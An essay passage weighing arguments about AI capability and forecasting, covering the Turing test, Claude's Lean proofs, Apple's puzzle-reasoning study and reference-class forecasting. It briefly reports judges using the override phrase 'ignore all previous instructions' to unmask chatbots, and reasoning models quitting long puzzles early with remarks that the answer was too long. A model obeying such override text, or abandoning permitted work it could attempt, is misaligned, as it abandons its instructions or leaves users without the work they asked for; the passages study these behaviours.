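The same framework can also support very different dates. Kokotajlo has recalled replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he found most plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the method gives 2030 as easily as 2050, he didn't admit that he had picked numbers to fit an intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right. The spreadsheet doesn't show which numbers are correct, but people who use it have to state their assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, and they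 can compare each of these with what happens. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) describes a forecasting project in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. Its author said so at the start and mapped out several possible paths instead of concentrating on one number.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, she attributed the change mostly to "thinking about things more" and to conversations with other people, and much less to events in the world. ChatGPT came out three months after the revision. In 2026, Alexander guessed that her expected date had since moved even earlier.

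## Does a machine have to resemble a human to count as capable?

Any forecast of when AI will match humans depends on what counts as a match. If a machine must do everything a person can do, in much the same way, it could transform the economy long before it meets that standard. Paul Armer thought critics of AI often set the standard this high or higher, and he answers two versions of it in his essay.

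### Landing in a tree

Armer called one argument against machine intelligence the invidious comparison. A critic finds some point on which a machine falls short of a person and concludes that the machine isn't intelligent at all. Armer replied that, by the same reasoning, an aircraft doesn't fly, because it can't land in a tree as a bird can.

The reply works against anyone who denies that a machine has one ability because it lacks another, a mistake that Armer's continuum of capability guards against. It doesn't work against a biologist who wants to leave an instrument in the rainforest canopy, because an airliner can't land in a tree, however fast it is. So the comparison is unfair only when the missing ability has nothing to do with the job.

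Other critics ask for something that hardly any person can do. Armer called this superexcellence, and his example was a critic who wanted a computer to prove Fermat's last theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote in about 1637 that he had a proof, but nobody ever found it, and Andrew Wiles published the first complete one in 1995. When Armer was writing, every person alive would have failed the critic's test.

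### From Fermat to Riemann

A machine has since done a version of what Armer's critic wanted. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written a complete proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude took 11 days, worked largely on its own and produced 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do the same thing and had led a community effort since 2024. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Wiles had already proved the theorem, and Claude's task was to put a known result into Lean. Armer's critic probably had a discovery in mind and could still have been unimpressed.

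That refusal became much harder to maintain two months later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and nobody had proved it since. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes the proof as a discovery made "working with Claude".

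Superexcellence would have been a poor guide to the limits of machines in August 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and had failed, though it found a new related result. A critic who took that failure as a sign of what AI could never do would have been wrong within about three months.

By Armer's reasoning, the proof puts Claude extremely high on one dimension of ability but is no evidence that Claude could run a shop. Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done without a mathematician.

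The proof doesn't look like a mathematician's work. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. Mathematicians nevertheless had very good reasons to accept it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four:

- Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
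- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, a level of scrutiny few human-written proofs receive.

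Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and it is hard to learn much from 250,000 pages of code. Somebody who wants to know why the hypothesis is true can therefore reasonably complain that the proof isn't very useful to them. But it would be unfair to say that Alpöge and Claude hadn't proved the hypothesis because a human would have written the proof more clearly.

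### Turing's game

The best-known demand that a machine resemble a person comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague, and in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell them apart. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

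Turing recognized that a machine might fail his imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He considered this a strong objection to the test, but said it need not trouble anyone whose machine passed. By his account, then, failing the test does little to show that a machine cannot think.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the Turing test, which many people still treated as the goal of AI research, had become a burden on the field. They compared it to a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference between it and a human, which could mean either that the machine is intelligent or that the judge didn't ask the right questions. They added that nobody can list the right questions in advance. In Turing's original game, for example, a man pretended to be a woman, and research had found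 that American women use more colour words than men do, such as "crimson" where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this can ask about colours, so a good player has to know it too, and every new finding about how people talk makes the game harder.

They also complained that the test allows only complete success. A player who seems wrong in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose, so a research team whose machine is most of the way to passing still has no success to report.

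Hayes and Ford's most important objection to the Turing test is that it rewards a machine for hiding its best abilities. A program that multiplies large numbers instantly has to pretend to be slow. One winner of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, made deliberate typing mistakes and then corrected them at human speed. Judges also took one woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford compare the tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They point out that the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people. They add that a dog would fail the test, although a machine with a dog's mind would be a remarkable achievement.

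Hayes and Ford wrote that no aircraft would ever pass a Turing test for flight, and they doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch. They were too cautious about landing on branches, since in 2021 engineers at Stanford gave a small drone legs and claws modelled on a falcon's, and it could perch in trees. Hayes and Ford also thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers, though they didn't predict this. They argued that even if it were always beyond them, AI would not have failed.

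### Eight messages and a verdict

Thirty years later, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen found that computers could converse well enough to pass a Turing test. They released their first results in 2025 and described the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify.

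In each game, a judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages. Some models got only brief background and instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a weak imitation.

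They later repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and 15-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human. A judge guessing at random would do so half the time.

| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
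| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Overall, judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over a real person 73 per cent of the time. This largely answers the complaint that the judges were detecting nothing, because random guessing would hardly ever produce such a clear preference for the machine. The judges also reliably spotted ELIZA, so they were paying some attention.

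The percentages put systems on a scale, but they don't resolve the complaint about partial progress, because the scale tracks capability poorly. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain quantum mechanics, yet it scored no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns people's statements back into questions. GPT-4.5's score rose by about 37 percentage points when its instructions described a shy young person, though the description added nothing to its knowledge. A research team that used the test to measure progress would learn more about its instructions than about its model.

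The judges' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. Ignorance was one of the better signs of a human, and some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so themselves. Hayes and Ford had expected something close to this, because once everybody knows that machines are good at arithmetic, being good at it no longer helps anyone seem human.

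Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain success, because in a direct contest the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. That is a reasonable point about typos and slang. However, GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, while the real people had no persona to follow. Jones and Bergen admit that people given the same instruction might have matched GPT-4.5.

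The judges were also ordinary people with no training and no reward for being right. Knowing more about language models did not make them more accurate. The most successful judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Experts who practised such methods for an hour might do much better, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying this. So the experiment shows that a suitably instructed model can pass for a stranger in a short text chat with an untrained judge, but not that the model is as intelligent as the stranger or could do the stranger's job.

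### The rest of the job

Employers have good reason to keep comparing machines with people because they want to know whether a machine can take over someone's work. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without anybody noticing. They conclude that current models could replace the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations, but few jobs consist only of such conversations.

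A language model may be good at answering the phone and booking appointments for a doctor's surgery. But the receptionist also lets in the plumber, chases a missing test result and notices that a man in the waiting room is about to faint. These tasks are unlikely to appear in a demonstration of AI, but the surgery still needs someone to do them.

Suppose ten surgeries have one receptionist each, and a machine takes over 80 per cent of the work. If the rest can be done from anywhere, two people can do it for all ten surgeries, and eight jobs disappear. If each surgery needs somebody at the desk, all ten jobs remain, though the employers may cut the hours or the pay. The number of jobs lost therefore depends on the part of the work that the machine can't do.

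Mistakes in the dull steps of a task can also spoil the work done in the impressive ones. If a task has 20 steps and a machine gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. It is therefore fair for an employer to ask about every step of the job, because a weakness in any of them can spoil the result.

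Alexey Guzey's satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, parts of which he wrote with GPT-3, shows how this reasonable demand can go wrong. It treats birds as the only known machines for "general flight" and complains that aircraft are far too specialised to match them. Its examples include an eagle throwing a goat off a cliff and then eating it, which no aeroplane has done even in a demonstration, and a cuckoo chick pushing its rivals' eggs out of a nest. The essay dismisses the objection that this has nothing to do with flying, because what counts is real-world performance at the things birds do. In the satire, messenger pigeons and hunting hawks are therefore safe in their jobs. If aircraft do improve, the pigeons can move into supervising them, and birds can invest in their children's education.

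Messenger pigeons lost work to the telegraph, which resembles them even less than an aeroplane does. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter used pigeons to fly share prices between Aachen and Brussels, where there was a gap in the telegraph line. When the gap closed the next year, he no longer needed them. The telegraph couldn't fly or find its way home, but it delivered the prices Reuter's customers were paying for.

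The whole-job argument still holds, with one correction. A machine has to supply everything the customer pays for, which may be much less than everything the worker does. Some of a receptionist's tasks exist only because the receptionist is a person. Someone has to arrange cover for lunch breaks and holidays, for instance, but an automated phone line takes neither. An employer can also reorganise the work so that a difficult task disappears. If patients check in on their phones and wait at home, nobody has to watch the waiting room. Anyone who lists a worker's present tasks and ticks off those a machine can do will therefore tend to underestimate how much of the work the machine can replace.

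But Guzey's joke is unfair to human workers in one respect. Eagles throw goats off cliffs for their own benefit, so nobody is worse off if an aircraft can't do it. Most of a receptionist's work is for other people, and a patient may suffer if a machine replaces the receptionist and leaves some of that work undone.

### When a beak helps

Sometimes a machine is useful because it resembles a living thing. Airports have long used falconers to keep other birds away from their runways, because gulls are afraid of falcons. In 2017 the airport in Edmonton, Canada, began flying the Robird, a drone with flapping wings and the shape and colouring of a peregrine falcon. An ordinary drone would be easier to build and could probably stay up longer, but the Robird works only if gulls take it for a falcon. It is almost exactly the aeroplane with a beak and feathers that Hayes and Ford made fun of, but the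 design makes sense for this job.

Machines may sometimes need to resemble people for better reasons than fooling them. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) argues that engineers should be free to use designs nothing like a human mind where only performance matters, as with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But where people have to understand or trust a system, as in medicine or the law, it may help if the system reasons in ways they can follow. Banerjee also thinks the comparison with flight may mislead, since the physical laws of flight are well understood, while intelligence is bound up with goals and values. Although passengers don't need an aeroplane to share their idea of fairness, a defendant might want that from a machine that advises a judge.

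Banerjee's position is sensible, but it combines two kinds of resemblance that don't always occur together. GPT-4.5 seemed human to most judges because it was instructed to pretend, which is a reason to trust it less. Hardly anything about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is human, yet mathematicians trust it because independent programs can check every line. The argument for human-like reasoning is therefore strongest where no such check exists. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI can't run it through Lean, and waiting to see whether the patient recovers may take too long. The doctor needs reasons to examine, and these will help only if they actually led the system to its answer.

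## Do the failures of today's machines show what later machines cannot do?

People who don't judge a machine by comparing it with a person often compare it with other machines. Alan Turing thought this was behind most claims about what machines could never do. The paper that introduced the imitation game (Turing, 1950) lists a number of these claims, including that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. People seldom argued for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were relying on experience. Everybody has seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, so it is natural to conclude that machines have to be like this.

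Turing called this scientific induction, or reasoning from observed cases to a general rule. He wrote that English children reason the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

### What was wrong with the sample

The English child has heard many people speak, but all in one country. Similarly, the machines that people knew in 1950 could all store very little information. Turing wrote that until recently even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare, and that a machine without much storage cannot behave in many different ways. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds nearly 40 million times as much as those thousand digits.

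Most of the machines in the sample were also built to do one thing. A lathe can't do a typewriter's job, but a digital computer can do a new job when somebody gives it a new program. Turing pointed out that this was already true of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never finished. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital machine. Ada Lovelace had written that the Engine could not originate anything. Turing agreed that she had no evidence it could, but her lack of evidence didn't show the Engine was incapable of it.

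Induction from past machines can be sound if the machines differ widely in whatever might cause the failure. For centuries inventors tried to build perpetual-motion machines with weights, water and magnets, and none came closer to working than the others. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for them. That decision was reasonable even before physicists explained the failures with the law of conservation of energy. In 1950, by contrast, hardly anybody had seen what a machine with a large memory would do.

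### A brain in the Empire State Building

Paul Armer described a related mistake, which he called false extrapolation. People work out what it would take to build a future machine from today's parts, and conclude that nobody will ever build it. In his example, from 1954, a brain made of vacuum tubes, the glass switches computers then used, would supposedly be too large to fit in the Empire State Building and need all the power of Niagara Falls.

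The figures for ENIAC, the American computer completed in 1945, make it possible to check this. ENIAC had 17,468 tubes and used about 150 kilowatts, so each tube accounted for

150,000 watts / 17,468 = 8.6 watts.

The 1954 claim, if anything, underestimated the power and space that vacuum tubes would need. Suppose an artificial brain needs one tube for each neuron. With ten billion neurons, a common estimate at the time, it would use 86 gigawatts. The power stations at Niagara can produce about 5 gigawatts today, so the brain would need about 17 Niagaras. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, it would need about 150. ENIAC's cabinets filled roughly 2,400 cubic feet, and at that density ten billion tubes would fill about 37 Empire State Buildings.

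The calculation was useless as a forecast because engineers stopped using tubes. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and in 1954 it built TRADIC, a computer with about 700 transistors that ran on less than 100 watts. Nvidia's B200 chip has 208 billion transistors and uses about 1,000 watts. That is about five billionths of a watt per transistor, less than a billionth of what ENIAC used per tube.

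The B200 has more transistors than a brain has neurons, but one transistor can't do the work of a neuron, which receives signals through thousands of synapses. The comparison shows only that power and space were not the obstacles they seemed to be in 1954.

*Technology Forecasting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains why forecasts that machines will never do something fail so often. A critic can show that a particular machine won't work by finding one bad part, but to show that nobody will reach the goal, the critic has to rule out every alternative part and method. If five independent methods each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

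Real methods are seldom independent, though, and may all run into the same obstacle. Gwern's main examples, the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, are also both successes. Fusion power has had several methods too, and none has succeeded yet. Gwern's argument is a good reply to somebody who says "never", but it doesn't show that a replacement for the failing part is on its way.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

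Some limits exist whether or not anyone can imagine a better part. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about a simple kind of neural network. In its most basic form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

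A perceptron like this can't compute the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the two weights a and b, and the threshold t:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b must be greater than t. But the last row requires that a + b not be greater than t. No weights can meet all four requirements, so neither more training nor a faster computer would help.

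Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons whose inputs come from detectors that each examine part of a picture. They proved that such a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector examines the whole picture.

A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, one unit outputs 1 if at least one of the inputs is 1, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A third unit, in the second layer, subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the difference is more than a half. This gives the right answer in all four cases, and all three units are ordinary perceptrons.

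Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train them. In the book they guessed that extending the work to many layers would prove "sterile". The guess was wrong, although their theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn useful things by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Developers train today's language models in the same way.

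### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported a failure that many readers took for a basic limit of language models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
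- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to change places along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each puzzle can be made longer without changing its rules, and a simulator can check every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each paired with a matching version that answers without long reasoning first. The tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

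On the easiest puzzles, the versions that answered without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size all the models scored close to zero. Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but reasoning models began to fail at about eight disks, which takes 255.

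Two other results suggested that length was not the only problem. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

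*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. It argued that if a billion-dollar system couldn't do the same, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI seemed "truly remote". It conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### The objections to the test

The most damaging reply came the same month, when Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included these impossible puzzles and given the models zero for not solving them.

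Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. This explains the failures with 13 disks or more, but not those with eight. Lawsen said the failures with fewer disks occurred because models often stop before they reach the limit. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

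When Lawsen asked several models for a short program instead of a list of moves, nearly all the programs solved the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He admitted that he had run few trials. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model has learned the method, not that the model can follow it for hundreds of moves.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results above five pairs. Their defence of the remaining results was strong. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, long before they would have run short of tokens. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

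Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to avoid the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but did worst with five pairs in a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty.

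### How small errors can look like a wall

Small mistakes add up over a long puzzle just as they do over the steps of a job, and this alone could produce a sudden failure at about eight disks. If p is the chance of getting each move right, the chance of s correct moves in a row is pˢ:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
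| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

In this calculation, each move is as hard with five disks as with eight. The success rate falls so suddenly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. For the same reason, a model that makes mistakes a tenth as often can manage only about three more disks.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of the puzzle with its ten disks numbered at random, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell roughly as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

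Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, again found sudden falls in accuracy when they tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They take this as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also give the formula pˢ for the Tower of Hanoi, and the table shows that a constant error rate alone produces a sudden fall, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a model is reasoning.

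Random errors don't explain all of Apple's results. Claude made its first wrong move after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would put both at about the same point. Some of the other failures came from stopping early, as Lawsen suspected. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated failures in which a model stopped and wrote that the task was too long from those in which it tried and made a mistake. Stopping accounted for 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the two main models in Apple's study, but 11 per cent for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

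Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no such remarks. This cut the behaviour by more than half and improved accuracy, so at least some of the failures came from a habit that developers could change. But a model that stops early might still have failed if it had continued, so these percentages don't show how many of the puzzles it could have solved.

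### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a team led from Cognizant AI Lab solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning. OpenAI had released the model two months before Apple's paper appeared.

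The team asked the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the method for solving the puzzle. The model answered each request several times, and the system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. The system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

If every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, the chance of completing s moves with a required lead of k votes is

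P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance is about 99.9 per cent. The model does not need to be more accurate, as long as it doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that models solving Checker Jumping made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when it copied a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one when it copied a long row of blue ones. Voting among several answers can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

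Pushkin and Abbé, at least one of whom works at Apple, dealt with this by also asking for eight moves at a time, from both the current position and the previous one, and combining the answers. GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of runs. Voting on single moves had never succeeded at that size. Each solution used about 43 million tokens, or more than 130,000 per move.

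Some newer models also do well without such elaborate help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems by itself and 91 per cent with a separate planning method. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that recent Gemini models succeeded at problems like Blocks World. Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem, at 13 million lines, is far longer than any answer in Apple's study, though a computer could catch each mistake in the proof.

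Shojaee and colleagues can fairly reply that they wanted to know what a model can do unaided. In the million-move experiment, people supplied the method and divided the work into single moves, so the result is weak evidence about planning. But the models Shojaee and colleagues tested also failed when the prompt contained the method, and the later experiments show that this part of the failure need not be permanent.

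### Where does the limit come from?

Anyone who infers a permanent limit from a machine's failure should be able to say what caused the failure. If the cause is a component, such as the vacuum tube, the limit lasts only until somebody finds a better component. If the cause is the design, engineers may be able to rearrange the same parts. For example, three perceptrons can compute XOR when arranged in two layers, but not in a single layer.

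Showing that a whole class of machines can't do something requires an argument that covers every possible design. Turing gave such an argument for digital computers in the 1930s, when he proved that no computer, however large or fast and whatever its parts or program, can correctly answer every question about whether some other computer will ever give a particular output. But he later added that people who used such theorems to argue that minds are superior to machines had never proved that minds are free of the same limit. Dreyfus's claim about digital computers is as broad as Turing's theorem, but Dreyfus had no proof of it.

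A correct proof about a whole class can also matter little in practice. Computer scientists have proved that predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in some simplified models, which means probably no method can solve every case quickly. *Technology Forecasting* uses protein folding as an example of how people misread such results. AlphaFold is accurate on many natural proteins because it doesn't have to solve every case a mathematician could invent.

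Physical laws, such as the one behind Landauer's limit, give the strongest reason to say that machines will never do a task, but a critic who relies on such a law still has to show that the task would violate it.

Some of the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, which is a reason to check a test before drawing conclusions from a model's failures. The study's other results did show that the models of early 2025 were weak at producing a long series of moves without help. Showing that this is a limit on language models in general would require a failure that persists through changes in the model, its training and the way people use it. Checker Jumping has not provided such a failure so far, because different models go wrong on largely different moves. Sceptics have a better case with work that nobody knows how to divide into small steps, which puzzles with a known solution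 can't test.

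## Can the history of other technologies forecast what AI will do?

Tests of today's AI systems reveal little about systems twenty years from now, so forecasters often turn to the history of other technologies. They usually borrow a method that psychologists developed for much smaller questions.

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a small team designing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a colleague who knew many similar projects how those had turned out. The colleague said that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He thought this team was probably below average. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that the work took eight years.

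Kahneman's colleague was using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The forecaster chooses the cases, finds the typical outcome and adjusts for anything unusual about the new case. Here that gives a 40 per cent chance of failure and, if the project doesn't fail, at least seven years to finish, or slightly worse because the team was weak. Kahneman called this the outside view. The team had taken the inside view, which means imagining the project's steps and adding up the time for each. People who do this tend to be too optimistic because they leave out the delays they can't foresee.

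The colleague had no trouble deciding which projects to count, because they were all attempts to write a school curriculum. It is much harder to decide which past events are like the arrival of human-level AI.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of cases

In October 2005 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sent *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* to a mailing list of futurists. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody can use the second method, called the outside view, to forecast when AI will arrive. He argued that the method needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable, and that people usually choose their analogies after they have decided on the answer.

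Hanson still proposed a reference class made up of events that somebody had predicted and called unlike anything before. Forecasters could count how many of them happened and how soon. Yudkowsky asked why they should use that class rather than all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a list of such events, so forecasters would also have to decide which ones to include. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

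Three years later Hanson published a forecast of this kind in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He divided human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady rate of growth:

| Era | What grew | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Population | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | Farming population | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

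Another jump of the same size would make the world economy double every three weeks (15 years / 250) to three months (15 years / 60). Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which doesn't match its own figures. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed the expectation of superintelligent AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed superintelligent AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the moment when human design began to replace evolution. The three classes imply, in turn, that nothing much will happen, that the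 economy will grow far faster, and that almost everything will change, and people will know which class was right only after the event.

Yudkowsky considers a class of past cases good for prediction if the new case differs from them about as much as they differ from one another. Suppose a student planned to finish the last three assignments about ten days early but finished them one or two days early. If the next assignment is similar, it will probably be about a day early too, whatever the student says. Hanson's eras fail this test, and they include only two speed-ups from which to predict a third. *The Outside View isn't magic* contrasts his series with Moore's law, which rests on much more evidence about a single kind of technology.

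Hanson replied that he had never treated the growth figures as conclusive. He added that both views rely on abstractions, so they differ only in degree, and the question is how well grounded those abstractions are.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, but this has also gone badly wrong. In 2008, he wrote in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that you might as well build a computer shaped like a little person and hope it would walk as build a neural network "and expect it to think". He was right that two things can share one property without sharing others, but he used this to dismiss neural networks, which all of today's leading AI systems are built on.

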